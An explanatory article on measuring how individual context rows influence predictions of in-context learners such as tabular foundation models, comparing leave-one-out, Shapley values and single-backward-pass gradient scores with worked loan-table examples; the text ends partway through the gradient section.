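# Gradient-based importance of data points in in-context learners, compared with leave-one-out and Shapley values

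## What does it mean for one data point to matter to a prediction?

Data attribution is the study of how much individual data points contribute to a model's predictions. A bank that predicts defaults from its past loans may want to know which of those loans raised the estimated risk of a new applicant. The most direct method is to remove one loan, predict again and record the change, called the loan's leave-one-out effect. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change a data point makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the points. Scoring every data point with either method takes many runs of the model. Derivatives, which give the rate at which the prediction changes as the data change, need much less computation, because they can be computed for all the data points at once.

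The shortcut is this simple only for some models. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that for networks that learn from examples in their input, "a single backpropagation is enough to obtain data point importance indicators". They included this in a list of ideas for future research and reported no experiment on it. Whether such indicators agree with the effect of removing the data depends on how the model uses its data.

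### Data in the weights and data in the input

Most neural networks learn by changing their weights, the numbers (often many millions of them) that determine what the network computes. Each training step starts with a forward pass, which runs the network from input to prediction. A loss function then turns the prediction and the correct answer into a single number, which is larger for worse predictions. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for one of 10%. Next, a backward pass, or backpropagation, applies the chain rule of calculus through the same computation in reverse to find the derivative of the loss with respect to everything that fed into it. The training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats these steps with the next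 batch of data. Once training ends, the model can make predictions without the data. What each loan contributed is now spread over the weights and mixed with the contributions of all the others.

An in-context learner keeps its weights fixed and takes the labelled examples as part of its input. Large language models made this practice familiar. A user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and adds an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. Each solved example is a context point, and the unsolved one is the query. The same approach works for tables. Older methods fit parameters to each dataset, whereas Google's TabFM takes the labelled rows and the rows to predict together, as one prompt (Kong and Das, *Introducing TabFM*, 2026). Models of this kind, pretrained to predict on new tables, are called tabular foundation models. A general language model can also take a table in its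 prompt, but *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) notes that earlier attempts were limited to a small number of examples and a few dozen columns.

An in-context learner makes a prediction without updating its weights, and it takes the context points as inputs. A backward pass can compute derivatives with respect to inputs as well as weights, so a single pass can give the derivative of the prediction with respect to each context point.

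### Attention as a weighted look-up

Information has to get from the context points to the query, and in current models it does so mainly through attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture. Attention resembles a look-up in a table where no entry matches exactly. The network computes a vector for the query and another, called the key, for each context point, then scores how well the query matches each key by taking their dot product. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result of the look-up is the weighted average of the context points' values, which are the vectors that carry their information.

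The classifier in *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a widely used tabular foundation model, ends in a look-up of this kind in which the values are simply the labels. For a yes-or-no label, with $s_n$ the score of context row $n$ and $y_n$ its label (1 or 0), the predicted probability is

$$p = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n\, y_n, \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{s_m}}.$$

The model computes several such averages in parallel and takes their mean. To see how removing a row changes one of these averages, suppose three past loans, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0 against a new applicant. A and C ended in default, and the predicted risk of default is 76%.

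| Loan | Outcome | Attention weight | Predicted risk without this loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | default | 0.67 | 27% |
| B | repaid | 0.24 | 100% |
| C | default | 0.09 | 73% |

Removing loan B changes the prediction ten times as much as removing loan C, although B has less than three times the weight. When a row is removed, softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining rows, so the effect depends on both the row's weight and how far its label differs from the remaining rows' labels. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, added a readout of the decoder's attention to its software in August 2026. As the example shows, such attention weights do not by themselves measure the effect of removing a row.

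In the full model, a row also affects the prediction through other rows. In the first model of the series, introduced in *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022), context rows attend to one another, while query rows attend only to context rows. TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a single vector, then follows the same pattern. Removing loan A therefore also changes the internal representations of loans B and C, which changes the scores in the final look-up. Queries do not affect each other in the attention layers, so the prediction for one applicant does not depend on who else is in the batch.

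It is an open question how literally to take the picture of a look-up. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) say they believe that these models generalise largely by retrieval, with a good model identifying the relevant rows and combining them well. They offer this as a perspective for further work. If it is right, a few rows should matter a great deal to any given query and most rows hardly at all.

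A large context works against such concentration because the softmax denominator grows with every added row, which flattens the weights and reduces the relevant rows' influence on the prediction. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TabICLv2* with an artificial task in which a single context row, the anchor, held the answer for 20 nearby queries, and then added as many as 15,000 irrelevant rows. Accuracy fell with ordinary softmax but stayed at 100% with a version that sharpens the scores as the context grows. Whether one row among thousands can matter to a prediction therefore depends partly on how the model is designed.

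### Pretraining and the size of the context

Since the weights stay the same for every new table, they must already contain a general procedure for learning from tables. Prior-data fitted networks, the family to which TabPFN belongs, acquire it from synthetic data. The developers write a program that generates random datasets, hide the labels of some rows, and train the network to predict the hidden labels from the remaining rows. The loss is the average of

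$$-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}}),$$

where $q_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $D_{\text{train}}$ the labelled rows and $(x_{\text{test}}, y_{\text{test}})$ a row whose label the network does not receive. The generating program plays the role of a Bayesian prior, a statement of which datasets are likely before one has looked at any. As Müller and colleagues explain, a network that minimises this loss approximates the prediction of a statistician who holds that prior and has just seen $D_{\text{train}}$.

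Hollmann and colleagues built much of their prior from structural causal models, which are random graphs where each variable is a function of its parents plus noise. Some variables serve as columns and one as the label. They trained their network on 18,000 batches of 512 datasets, about nine million small tables, in 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Its successors were trained on more, or larger, tables. TabICLv2 used about 35 million datasets, the largest with 60,000 rows, and TabFM used hundreds of millions. TabDPT, another tabular foundation model, was pretrained on real tables instead.

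The number of rows that fit in the context has grown a thousandfold in four years. The figures below come from the TabPFN-3 report, from Qu and colleagues, and from the *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from Amazon.

| Model | Context rows | Columns and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 columns |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 columns |
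| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 columns |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 columns; 100,000 rows at 2,000 columns, 1,000 rows at 20,000 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,000,000 | 500 columns, in under 50 GB of GPU memory |
| Mitra-v2 | 32,768 | pretrained on at most 5,120 rows |

The limits for TabPFN mark the range in which benchmarks show state-of-the-art accuracy, and the software may accept more. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, calls such limits soft and gives only 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5, half the figure in the table. Memory sets a harder limit. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a setup in which one 80 GB processor can hold 4 million rows but not 4.5 million. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to TabPFN-3 in *TabPFN-3.5*.

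Computing time also grows steeply with context size. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, state that a forward pass with $N_c$ context rows and $N_q$ queries takes time on the order of $N_c(N_c + N_q)$, so ten times as many context rows take about a hundred times as long. Recent versions of TabPFN store the processed context and reuse it for later queries. This does not save time when a row is deleted, because the stored states of all the other rows already reflect the deleted row.

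### Deletion as retraining

To learn what a conventional model would have predicted without loan 17, the bank has to retrain it without that loan. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, and the result is noisy. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. The effect of one loan among many thousands can easily be too small to distinguish from that variation.

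For an in-context learner, answering the same question takes one forward pass. The bank deletes loan 17 from the input and runs the model again, without retraining, because the weights never depended on that loan. In *TICDA*, a paper on data attribution for tabular foundation models, Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) define the leave-one-out effect as the change in the frozen model's loss on a query when one context point is removed. Measuring this effect for every row in a context of $n$ rows takes $n$ such passes, which is slow but feasible for contexts of moderate size. They limited their contexts to 4,096 rows and ran all the deletions.

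The blog post *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* compares the running time of two standard ways of measuring how much a column, rather than a row, matters. One shuffles the column's values without retraining the model, and the other drops the column and retrains. Dropping the column took about ten times as long as shuffling it for a random forest, a conventional model built from decision trees, but about the same time for TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2.

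With in-context learners, researchers can use little compute to get a gradient score for each context point, then delete the points one at a time and measure how far off the scores were. This check is rarely possible elsewhere. Tables suit it especially well because the order of their rows has no meaning. Mitra-v2, for example, uses no information about position, so deleting a row changes nothing else about the input, whereas deleting an example from a language-model prompt also shifts the position of every example after it.

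The measurement is exact only if nothing else changes along with the row. TabPFN-3 averages the predictions of several estimators, each with its own random arrangement and rescaling of the data. For tables of more than 100,000 rows, it also chooses columns using a small tree model fitted to a sample of the rows. A careful experiment has to hold the random choices fixed while still letting the preprocessing adapt to the smaller table. The argument doesn't apply to Mitra-v2 in its default configuration, because it fine-tunes eight copies of the network on the user's table. Their weights depend on loan 17, and deleting the loan from the input afterwards doesn't remove its effect on them.

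Moreover, deletion shows how the model behaves, which may be a poor guide to the value of the evidence. Müller and colleagues give an example with coin flips. When their network's context contains only heads, the network cannot tell a few heads from many, because a weighted average of identical entries is the same however many there are. Someone who starts with no view about the coin's bias should put the probability of another head at 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten, but the network gives the same answer in both cases. Removing one of ten heads therefore has zero measured effect, which correctly describes the network, even though the tenth head is evidence about the coin.

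### Three questions about a data point

"How much does this point matter?" can mean several things, and the bank's loan table offers an example of each.

An applicant refused a loan may ask which past cases led to the refusal. To find out which ones moved the prediction, the bank can delete past loans one at a time and predict again. It might find that the predicted risk of default drops from 30% to 22% without a certain defaulted loan to a customer with similar income and debts. The bank has to compare probabilities because computing the loss requires the true outcome, and nobody yet knows whether the applicant would have repaid. Once the outcome is known, the change in loss also shows whether the old loan made the prediction better or worse.

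The bank may instead want to cut its table from 50,000 loans to 5,000 so that predictions take less compute. It then needs to know which points help accuracy overall, which it can estimate by averaging each point's effect over a validation set (labelled rows kept out of the context). The choice of rows can improve or worsen predictions. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* compared selected contexts with random ones of the same size and found that the selection itself, not just the smaller context, produced gains. In one case, selection made predictions worse, and replacing the selected rows with random ones fixed this.

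Or the bank may want to find an error in its records, such as a repaid loan that a clerk entered as a default. To find rows that look mislabelled, one uses each row as its own query and measures how much worse the model predicts its label when the row is removed from the context. If the loss jumps, only the row's own entry supported that label, and similar loans suggest the other one. Benihaddadene and colleagues call their estimate of this quantity self-influence. A high value is a reason to check the file, but it doesn't prove an error, since a careful borrower who really did default after an accident would have a similar value.

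That unusual but genuine default might look mislabelled, sharply raise the predicted risk of one similar applicant, and still improve accuracy on average. A clerical error among a thousand near-identical loans might be easy to spot but change few predictions, if any. Benihaddadene and colleagues therefore use a separate test for each purpose. They compare the scores with the measured effects of deleting rows, remove the lowest-scoring rows and check accuracy on new data, and deliberately corrupt a fifth of the labels to see whether the scores find them.

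## What do leave-one-out and Shapley values measure, and what do they cost?

Leave-one-out and Shapley values both start from a value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the data. For an in-context learner, $v(S)$ comes from running the frozen model with only the points in $S$ as context. It can be the model's predicted probability for one query, the negative loss on that query (so that higher is better), or the accuracy on a validation set.

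### Two definitions

Let $D$ be the full set of $n$ points. The leave-one-out contribution of point $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is positive when the point raises the value. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the method to a 1977 paper by the statistician R. Dennis Cook, who wanted to find influential observations in linear regression.

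Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of cooperation among the players of a game. Here the players are data points:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big].$$

The bracket is the point's marginal contribution, the change in value when it is added to the subset $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of that size, so the formula averages the contributions within each size and then averages over the $n$ possible sizes. The result equals the point's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the points could be added.

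Leave-one-out is the term of this sum in which point $i$ comes last, and its weight is $1/n$. In a table of 1,000 loans, that weight is a thousandth, while half of the total weight falls on contexts of fewer than 500 loans. A Shapley value therefore mostly measures a loan's effect in contexts that the bank does not use.

### Three context points

The smallest useful example is a one-layer attention learner, which predicts the weighted average of its context labels. With three context points that have attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and labels 1, 0 and 0, it predicts 0.6. Removing a point scales up the remaining weights proportionally so that they still sum to one. An empty context has no labels to average, so its prediction is defined as 0.5.

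Removing point 1 leaves only zeros, so the prediction falls to 0. Removing point 2 raises it to 0.6/0.7 = 0.857, and removing point 3 raises it to 0.6/0.9 = 0.667. The leave-one-out contributions are therefore +0.600, −0.257 and −0.067. For the Shapley values, the table lists what each point adds in each of the six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
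| 1, 2, 3 | +0.500 | −0.333 | −0.067 |
| 1, 3, 2 | +0.500 | −0.257 | −0.143 |
| 2, 1, 3 | +0.667 | −0.500 | −0.067 |
| 2, 3, 1 | +0.600 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | +0.857 | −0.257 | −0.500 |
| 3, 2, 1 | +0.600 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.621 | −0.308 | −0.213 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.600 | −0.257 | −0.067 |

The two methods rank the points in the same order and give point 1 nearly the same value, but the Shapley value of point 3 is more than three times its leave-one-out contribution. Most of that value (0.167 of the 0.213) comes from the two orders in which point 3 is added first and the prediction changes from the default of 0.5 to point 3's label. If the empty context had predicted 0 instead, the Shapley values would have been +0.787, −0.141 and −0.046, but the leave-one-out contributions would not have changed. Shapley values therefore depend on how the model behaves with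 almost no data, where a real in-context learner may be unreliable.

A Shapley value also does not give the effect of deleting a point. Deleting point 3 raises the prediction to 0.667, not to the 0.813 that its Shapley value of −0.213 would suggest.

### The axioms

The case for Shapley values rests on fairness. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, had a practical reason to care about it: they were building a data market with a large American hospital, in which analysts would pay to train models on patients' records and the patients would share the payment. They wanted a division with these properties:

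- The shares add up to the whole, $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Two points that add the same amount to every subset receive the same value (symmetry).
- A point that never changes anything receives zero.
- If the value function is a sum, for example over several queries, a point's value is the sum of its values for the parts (additivity).

Only the Shapley value has all four properties. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley and rejected leave-one-out as inequitable. However, their conditions don't include efficiency, the only one of the four properties that leave-one-out lacks. For instance, if two points add the same amount to every subset, leave-one-out gives them equal values, because removing either one leaves the same value behind. In the example, the whole context moved the prediction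 by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The Shapley values add up to exactly that amount, but the leave-one-out contributions add up to 0.276.

Shares need to add up when a hospital divides a fixed payment, but not when a bank wants to know how deleting loan 17 would change a prediction. The leave-one-out effect measures that change directly.

### Duplicates

A more serious weakness of leave-one-out is that it can understate the importance of data points that repeat one another. If we split point 1 into two identical points of weight 0.3 each, both with label 1, the model still predicts 0.6. Removing one of them lowers the prediction to 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of only 0.171. Removing both lowers it by 0.6, far more than twice that amount, because when only one is removed, the other still provides evidence for label 1. Someone who deletes every row with a small leave-one-out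 contribution could delete both and lose all the evidence for label 1.

Shapley values handle duplicates better, because each twin is added before the other in half of all orders. Each twin has a value of 0.331. Their total of 0.661 is slightly more than the 0.621 that the single point had, so a supplier paid by Shapley value would gain from splitting a record in two, even though the prediction is the same.

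Equal Shapley values can also hide duplication. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three clients and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source, and any two clients together score 2/3. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from the same two sources, and client 3 holds data from the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, but in the second, clients 1 and 2 together score only 2/3, while clients 1 and 3 score 1. A buyer who can only buy data from two clients cannot tell from the Shapley values which pair to choose.

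### Counting the model calls

For an in-context learner, each call to the value function is a forward pass, which can serve a whole batch of queries. Leave-one-out takes one call with the full context and one for each of the $n$ deletions. Exact Shapley values take one call for each of the $2^n$ subsets, which is 8 calls for three points, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Shapley* that the exact calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult search problem, so a general shortcut is unlikely.

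| Method | Calls for $n$ points | For $n$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 1,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | about $10^{301}$ |
| Permutation sampling with $m$ orders | $mn$ | 1,000 per order |
| Regression on $m$ sampled subsets | $m$ | usually at least 1,000 |

Permutation sampling draws a random order, adds the points one by one, runs the model after each addition and credits each point with the change. Repeating this for many orders and averaging gives an unbiased estimate. Guarantees are expensive, though. Jia and colleagues derive that

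$$m = \frac{2 r^2 n}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders are enough to keep the combined error of all $n$ values (the square root of the sum of squared errors) below $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, where $r$ is the range of the value function. For 1,000 points, a range of 1, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, this comes to 2.1 million orders and 2.1 billion calls. In general the number of calls grows as $n^2 \log n$.

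Their alternative borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples to run fewer tests. The method draws random subsets, runs the model once on each, and uses every result to estimate the differences in value between all pairs of points. It then finds values that match these differences and add up to the right total. The number of calls grows only as $n(\log n)^2$. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) later tightened the analysis.

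In practice, most people sample orders and stop early. Ghorbani and Zou stop going through an order once the score is within a small tolerance of the score for the full data, and count the remaining contributions as zero. They argue that an extra point matters less as the dataset grows, and that a finite test set makes the score noisy anyway. Their truncated Monte Carlo method avoids many calls, but the contributions it sets to zero are the late ones, which most resemble leave-one-out.

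The regression approach treats the Shapley values as coefficients. One fits an additive model, $v(S) \approx v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$, to all subsets except the empty and the full one, gives a subset of size $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

and requires the coefficients to add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. The best fit is exactly the Shapley values. In the three-point example, the six subsets of one or two points all have equal weight, and the fit returns +0.621, −0.308 and −0.213. Kernel SHAP, a widely used program for explaining predictions by their input columns, runs this regression on a random sample of subsets. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) describes two refinements: drawing each subset together with its complement, so that every player appears in the same number of samples, and never drawing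 a subset twice.

Total compute time depends on the size of each context as well as the number of calls, because the time for a forward pass grows roughly with the square of the context size. If processing the context takes up most of the time, the growing contexts of one sampled order for Shapley values together take about a third as long as the $n$ nearly full contexts of leave-one-out.

### When Shapley values do better

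Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, compared the two methods in a case simple enough for exact formulas. A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier averages the labels of the $K$ training points closest to the query, which resembles attention with equal weights on $K$ points and none on the rest. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th nearest point has the correct label and 0 otherwise, and let the value be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Then the leave-one-out contribution is

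$$\text{LOO}_i = \frac{c_i - c_{K+1}}{K} \quad \text{for } i \le K,$$

and zero for all other points, because the next neighbour in line replaces a deleted one. The Shapley values follow from a recursion that starts with the farthest point:

$$\phi_n = \frac{c_n}{n}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K, i)}{i}.$$

Suppose a $K$-nearest-neighbor classifier has $K = 1$ and three training points, of which the two nearest have the correct label and the third does not. All leave-one-out contributions are zero, because the prediction stays correct whichever point is removed. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Computing them takes time on the order of $n \log n$ for $n$ points, mostly to sort the points by distance, and requires no retraining.

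They proved that if one point has a higher Shapley value than another in this classifier, it also adds more on average to a random set of other data. Leave-one-out guarantees this only when both points are among the $K$ nearest. Shapley values are themselves averages over random sets, so this criterion favours them. The criterion suits someone who will reuse the data in unknown combinations better than someone with a fixed context.

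A second theorem concerns models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training point can change the result. Both leave-one-out scores and Shapley values shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, but the upper bound on leave-one-out scores shrinks faster, because the bound on Shapley values is an average over datasets of all sizes, including small ones where single points still matter. Since these are only upper bounds, they do not prove that Shapley values are larger than leave-one-out scores.

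The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In one, the researchers scored 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection by their value for recognising digits from another collection, USPS, then retrained on the images with positive scores. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 44.9% with truncated Monte Carlo Shapley values and to 47.0% with the nearest-neighbour Shapley formula, but fell to 29.4% with leave-one-out. In the reverse direction, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 29.6% and 29.8% with the two Shapley methods, but only to 23.5% with leave-one-out.

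Ghorbani and Zou had found something similar with mislabelled data. They flipped 600 of 3,000 labels in a spam dataset, and 100 of 1,000 in each of two image datasets. People checking the data from the lowest score upwards found the errors soonest when the scores were Shapley values. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but for the other two models it was about as good as checking at random.

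Part of this gap may come from how these studies measure leave-one-out. With 1,000 test examples, accuracy moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and deleting one training point often changes no answers. Noise from retraining can also hide a small effect. Measuring the loss of a frozen in-context learner avoids both problems, so leave-one-out's poor results on trained networks do not necessarily apply to in-context learners.

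Shapley values can be unreliable for selecting data. Wang and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the value function, no rule based only on Shapley values can compare two datasets more reliably than guessing, and they extended the result to leave-one-out. Selection does work when the data divide into good and bad points and replacing a bad point with a good one never lowers the dataset's value. In their experiments with logistic regression, subsets with high Shapley values were about as good as random subsets when all labels were clean. When many labels were flipped, the subsets with high Shapley values matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

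### Exploiting locality

If only a few points can affect a given prediction, most of the $2^n$ subsets are redundant. Yang and colleagues choose a support set for each query, such as its nearest neighbours or the training points that reach the same part of a decision tree. They compute Shapley values among those points alone and assign zero to all others. A support set of 10 points has 1,024 subsets, however large the full dataset is. The result is exact if the outside points have no effect. Otherwise, the error for a point in the support set is at most half the total amount by which outside points can change its marginal contribution, because each outside point comes before the support point in only half of all orders.

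Their algorithm also reuses models between queries whose support sets overlap, training once on each shared subset and evaluating the result on both queries. In a test with a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, sampling over the whole dataset took 1,126 million model trainings. Restricting the samples to the support sets cut this to 9.0 million, and reuse cut it further to 0.9 million. Locality helped less for a support vector machine, whose support sets held about 30% of the data. Without reuse, the local method needed 32 million trainings, compared with 4.9 million for truncated Monte Carlo on the full dataset.

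The correlation between local and global values ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across four kinds of model. On MNIST it rose from 0.44 with one point in the support set to 0.84 with ten and 0.90 with twenty. Closer agreement did not make the scores more useful for selecting training data. Training on the tenth of the data with the highest local scores gave 71.7% accuracy with a support set of three and 70.5% with twenty, compared with 60.0% when the global estimate was used to select the data. Yang and colleagues attribute the local scores' advantage to more stable rankings, since the global estimate itself comes from sampling.

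None of the four models was an in-context learner. Reuse would be easy with an in-context learner, because one forward pass can process many queries with the same context. Locality is more doubtful, because softmax gives every point a nonzero weight, and a point with little weight in the full context can get most of the weight in a small one. In the three-point example, point 3 has only a tenth of the attention, but leaving it out of the support set changes the value of point 1 from +0.621 to +0.583 and the value of point 2 from −0.308 to −0.417.

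### Data valuation inside in-context learners

The first TabPFN could take only about 1,000 rows as context, so it was important to choose them well. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used Data Shapley to choose 512 rows out of 3,072. They drew 9,216 random subsets of 256 to 512 rows and measured TabPFN's loss on 512 validation rows with each subset as the context. They then used a weighted linear regression to attribute the losses to individual rows, and kept the 512 rows with the lowest coefficients, the ones that reduced the loss most.

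On 1,024 new rows, the chosen contexts gave a higher AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) than random contexts of the same size on all three datasets. The average gains over five runs were 0.57%, 1.52% and 3.3%. The researchers picked these datasets because earlier work suggested that better contexts would help there, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

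The method needs at least as many subsets as rows because the regression has one coefficient per row. Rundel and colleagues call their nearly 10,000 forward passes notably expensive, but leave-one-out would have needed contexts of 3,071 rows, three times what the model could handle. Even on a model without that limit, the 3,072 deletions would take about ten times as long by the formula for attention's compute, because each pass is much larger. Since the subsets are small, the scores are not true Shapley values. They measure what a row adds to contexts of 256 to 512 rows, which is the range that matters to the bank or any other user of this TabPFN.

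*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapts truncated Monte Carlo sampling to prompts. The method draws a few demonstrations from a pool, puts them in random order and starts with a prompt that contains only the instruction. It then adds the demonstrations one at a time and records how the accuracy on a development set changes. Language models are sensitive to the order of a prompt, so $v$ is no longer a function of the set alone, and averaging over orders also averages out the effect of position. A variant, Beta-DemoShapley, gives more weight to short prompts. *DemoShapley* leaves changes below a threshold out of the average, whereas Ghorbani and Zou would count their truncated contributions as zero. Leaving them out can exaggerate the value of a demonstration that rarely makes a difference.

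Xie and colleagues tested four language models, now several generations old. When they filled prompts for detecting toxic comments with the demonstrations each method scored highest, Llama 3 reached 86.7% accuracy with DemoShapley and 80.3% with leave-one-out, and Mistral reached 82.1% and 65.3%. To test transfer, they gave 32 film reviews to GPT-J as demonstrations and asked it to judge the sentiment of financial news. It scored 67.4% with reviews chosen by DemoShapley, 58.2% with leave-one-out, 56.8% with randomly chosen reviews and 55.3% with no demonstrations.

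DemoShapley was less convincing at finding flipped labels. With 10 flipped labels among 100 demonstrations, a random ranking would put two of the flipped ones in the bottom 20 on average. With ChatGPT-3.5 on toxic comments, DemoShapley put seven there and leave-one-out put six. On census records, DemoShapley put five there and leave-one-out put two, but two simpler methods each put six. One scores a demonstration by the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it, and the other takes that average and subtracts the average accuracy of the prompts without it.

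Only a few orders can be sampled for a large table. Benihaddadene and colleagues limited DemoShapley to eight orders for contexts of up to 4,096 rows, which still takes up to 32,768 forward passes without truncation. In the three-point example, eight random orders would give point 3 a standard error of about 0.07, a third of its Shapley value. In a context of 4,096 rows, a given row also has only about a 2% chance of being among the first ten in at least one of the eight orders, so its estimate almost never includes the small contexts in which a single row can change the prediction most. The estimate mainly reflects contexts of hundreds or thousands of rows, and should therefore be closer to leave-one-out than the exact Shapley value is.

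## How does one backward pass score every point in the context?

Leave-one-out and Shapley values use only a model's predictions, so the computation they need grows with the number of contexts tried. A backward pass scores all the context points at once by computing gradients through the model's internals for a single run. Müller and colleagues suggested such scores but did not test them or specify what to differentiate with respect to.

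A loan in a table is a row of values with a label, and an ordinary model has no variable for how much of the row is present. One can add such a variable and take the gradient with respect to it, or take the gradient with respect to something already in the model, such as the label or the vector that represents the row. These choices give different scores.

### Removal weights

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, build gradual removal into attention. Each removable token $j$ gets a removal weight $w_j$ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). At position $t$, an attention head then outputs

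$$o_t(w) = \frac{\sum_j M_{tj}\,(1-w_j)\,e^{a_{tj}}\,u_j}{\sum_j M_{tj}\,(1-w_j)\,e^{a_{tj}}},$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the score of position $t$ against position $j$, $u_j$ is the value vector at $j$, and $M_{tj}$ is 1 if $t$ may attend to $j$ and 0 otherwise. For positions that must stay, such as the user's question, $w_j$ is always 0.

With every $w_j = 0$, this is ordinary softmax attention. Setting $w_j = 1$ removes token $j$ from both sums, and the remaining attention weights still add up to one. The same $w_j$ applies in every head of every layer, and a language model's positions exchange information only through attention. The rest of the network therefore computes exactly what it would compute without the token, provided that the other tokens keep their position numbers. This condition doesn't matter for tables, because the order of the rows has no meaning. Every position must also be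 able to attend to something outside the removable context, such as the start-of-text marker, or the denominator could become zero.

The first-order score of point $i$ is

$$g_i = -\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=0},$$

where $f$ is the prediction. The minus sign makes the score positive for a point that raises the prediction, as with leave-one-out contributions. In code, multiplying $e^{a}$ by $1-w$ is the same as adding $\log(1-w)$ to the attention score, and the derivative of that logarithm at $w=0$ is −1. A programmer can therefore add a variable with the value zero to all of a row's attention scores. The derivative with respect to that variable is $g_i$.

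Liaw and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to implement partial removal in a prompt. The choice affects the score. Replacing $1-w$ with $(1-w)^2$ would leave the model's behavior at $w=0$ and $w=1$ unchanged but double every derivative at $w=0$. The linear version has a natural meaning in attention, because a row at $w=0.5$ counts as half a row. Any such change leaves the ranking the same as long as all points share the same formula.

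### The factor of one minus the attention share

The one-layer attention learner from the previous section shows how far the derivative is from the effect of deletion. Its three context points have attention shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and labels 1, 0 and 0. Let $p_i$ be the attention share of point $i$, $y_i$ its label, and $f_{-i}$ the prediction without it. The full prediction is a mixture, $f = p_i y_i + (1-p_i) f_{-i}$, so the leave-one-out contribution is

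$$\text{LOO}_i = f - f_{-i} = p_i\,(y_i - f_{-i}).$$

With removal weight $w$ on point $i$ alone, its share falls from $p_i$ to $(1-w)p_i/(1-wp_i)$, and the prediction becomes

$$f(w) = f_{-i} + \frac{(1-w)\,p_i}{1-w\,p_i}\,(y_i - f_{-i}).$$

At $w=0$ the fraction has the derivative $-p_i(1-p_i)$, which gives

$$g_i = (1-p_i)\,p_i\,(y_i - f_{-i}) = (1-p_i)\,\text{LOO}_i.$$

The three scores are +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, and the leave-one-out contributions are +0.600, −0.257 and −0.067. The order is the same, but the scores are only 40% of the true effect for point 1, 70% for point 2 and 90% for point 3.

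The shortfall arises because when a point begins to fade, softmax redistributes the weight it loses to all points in proportion to their shares. The fading point is included, so point 1 gets back 60% of what it loses. At $w=0.5$ the prediction has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.429, less than a third of the way to zero. The prediction falls at a rate of 0.24 at the start and 1.5 at the end, and the derivative at $w=0$ measures only the initial rate.

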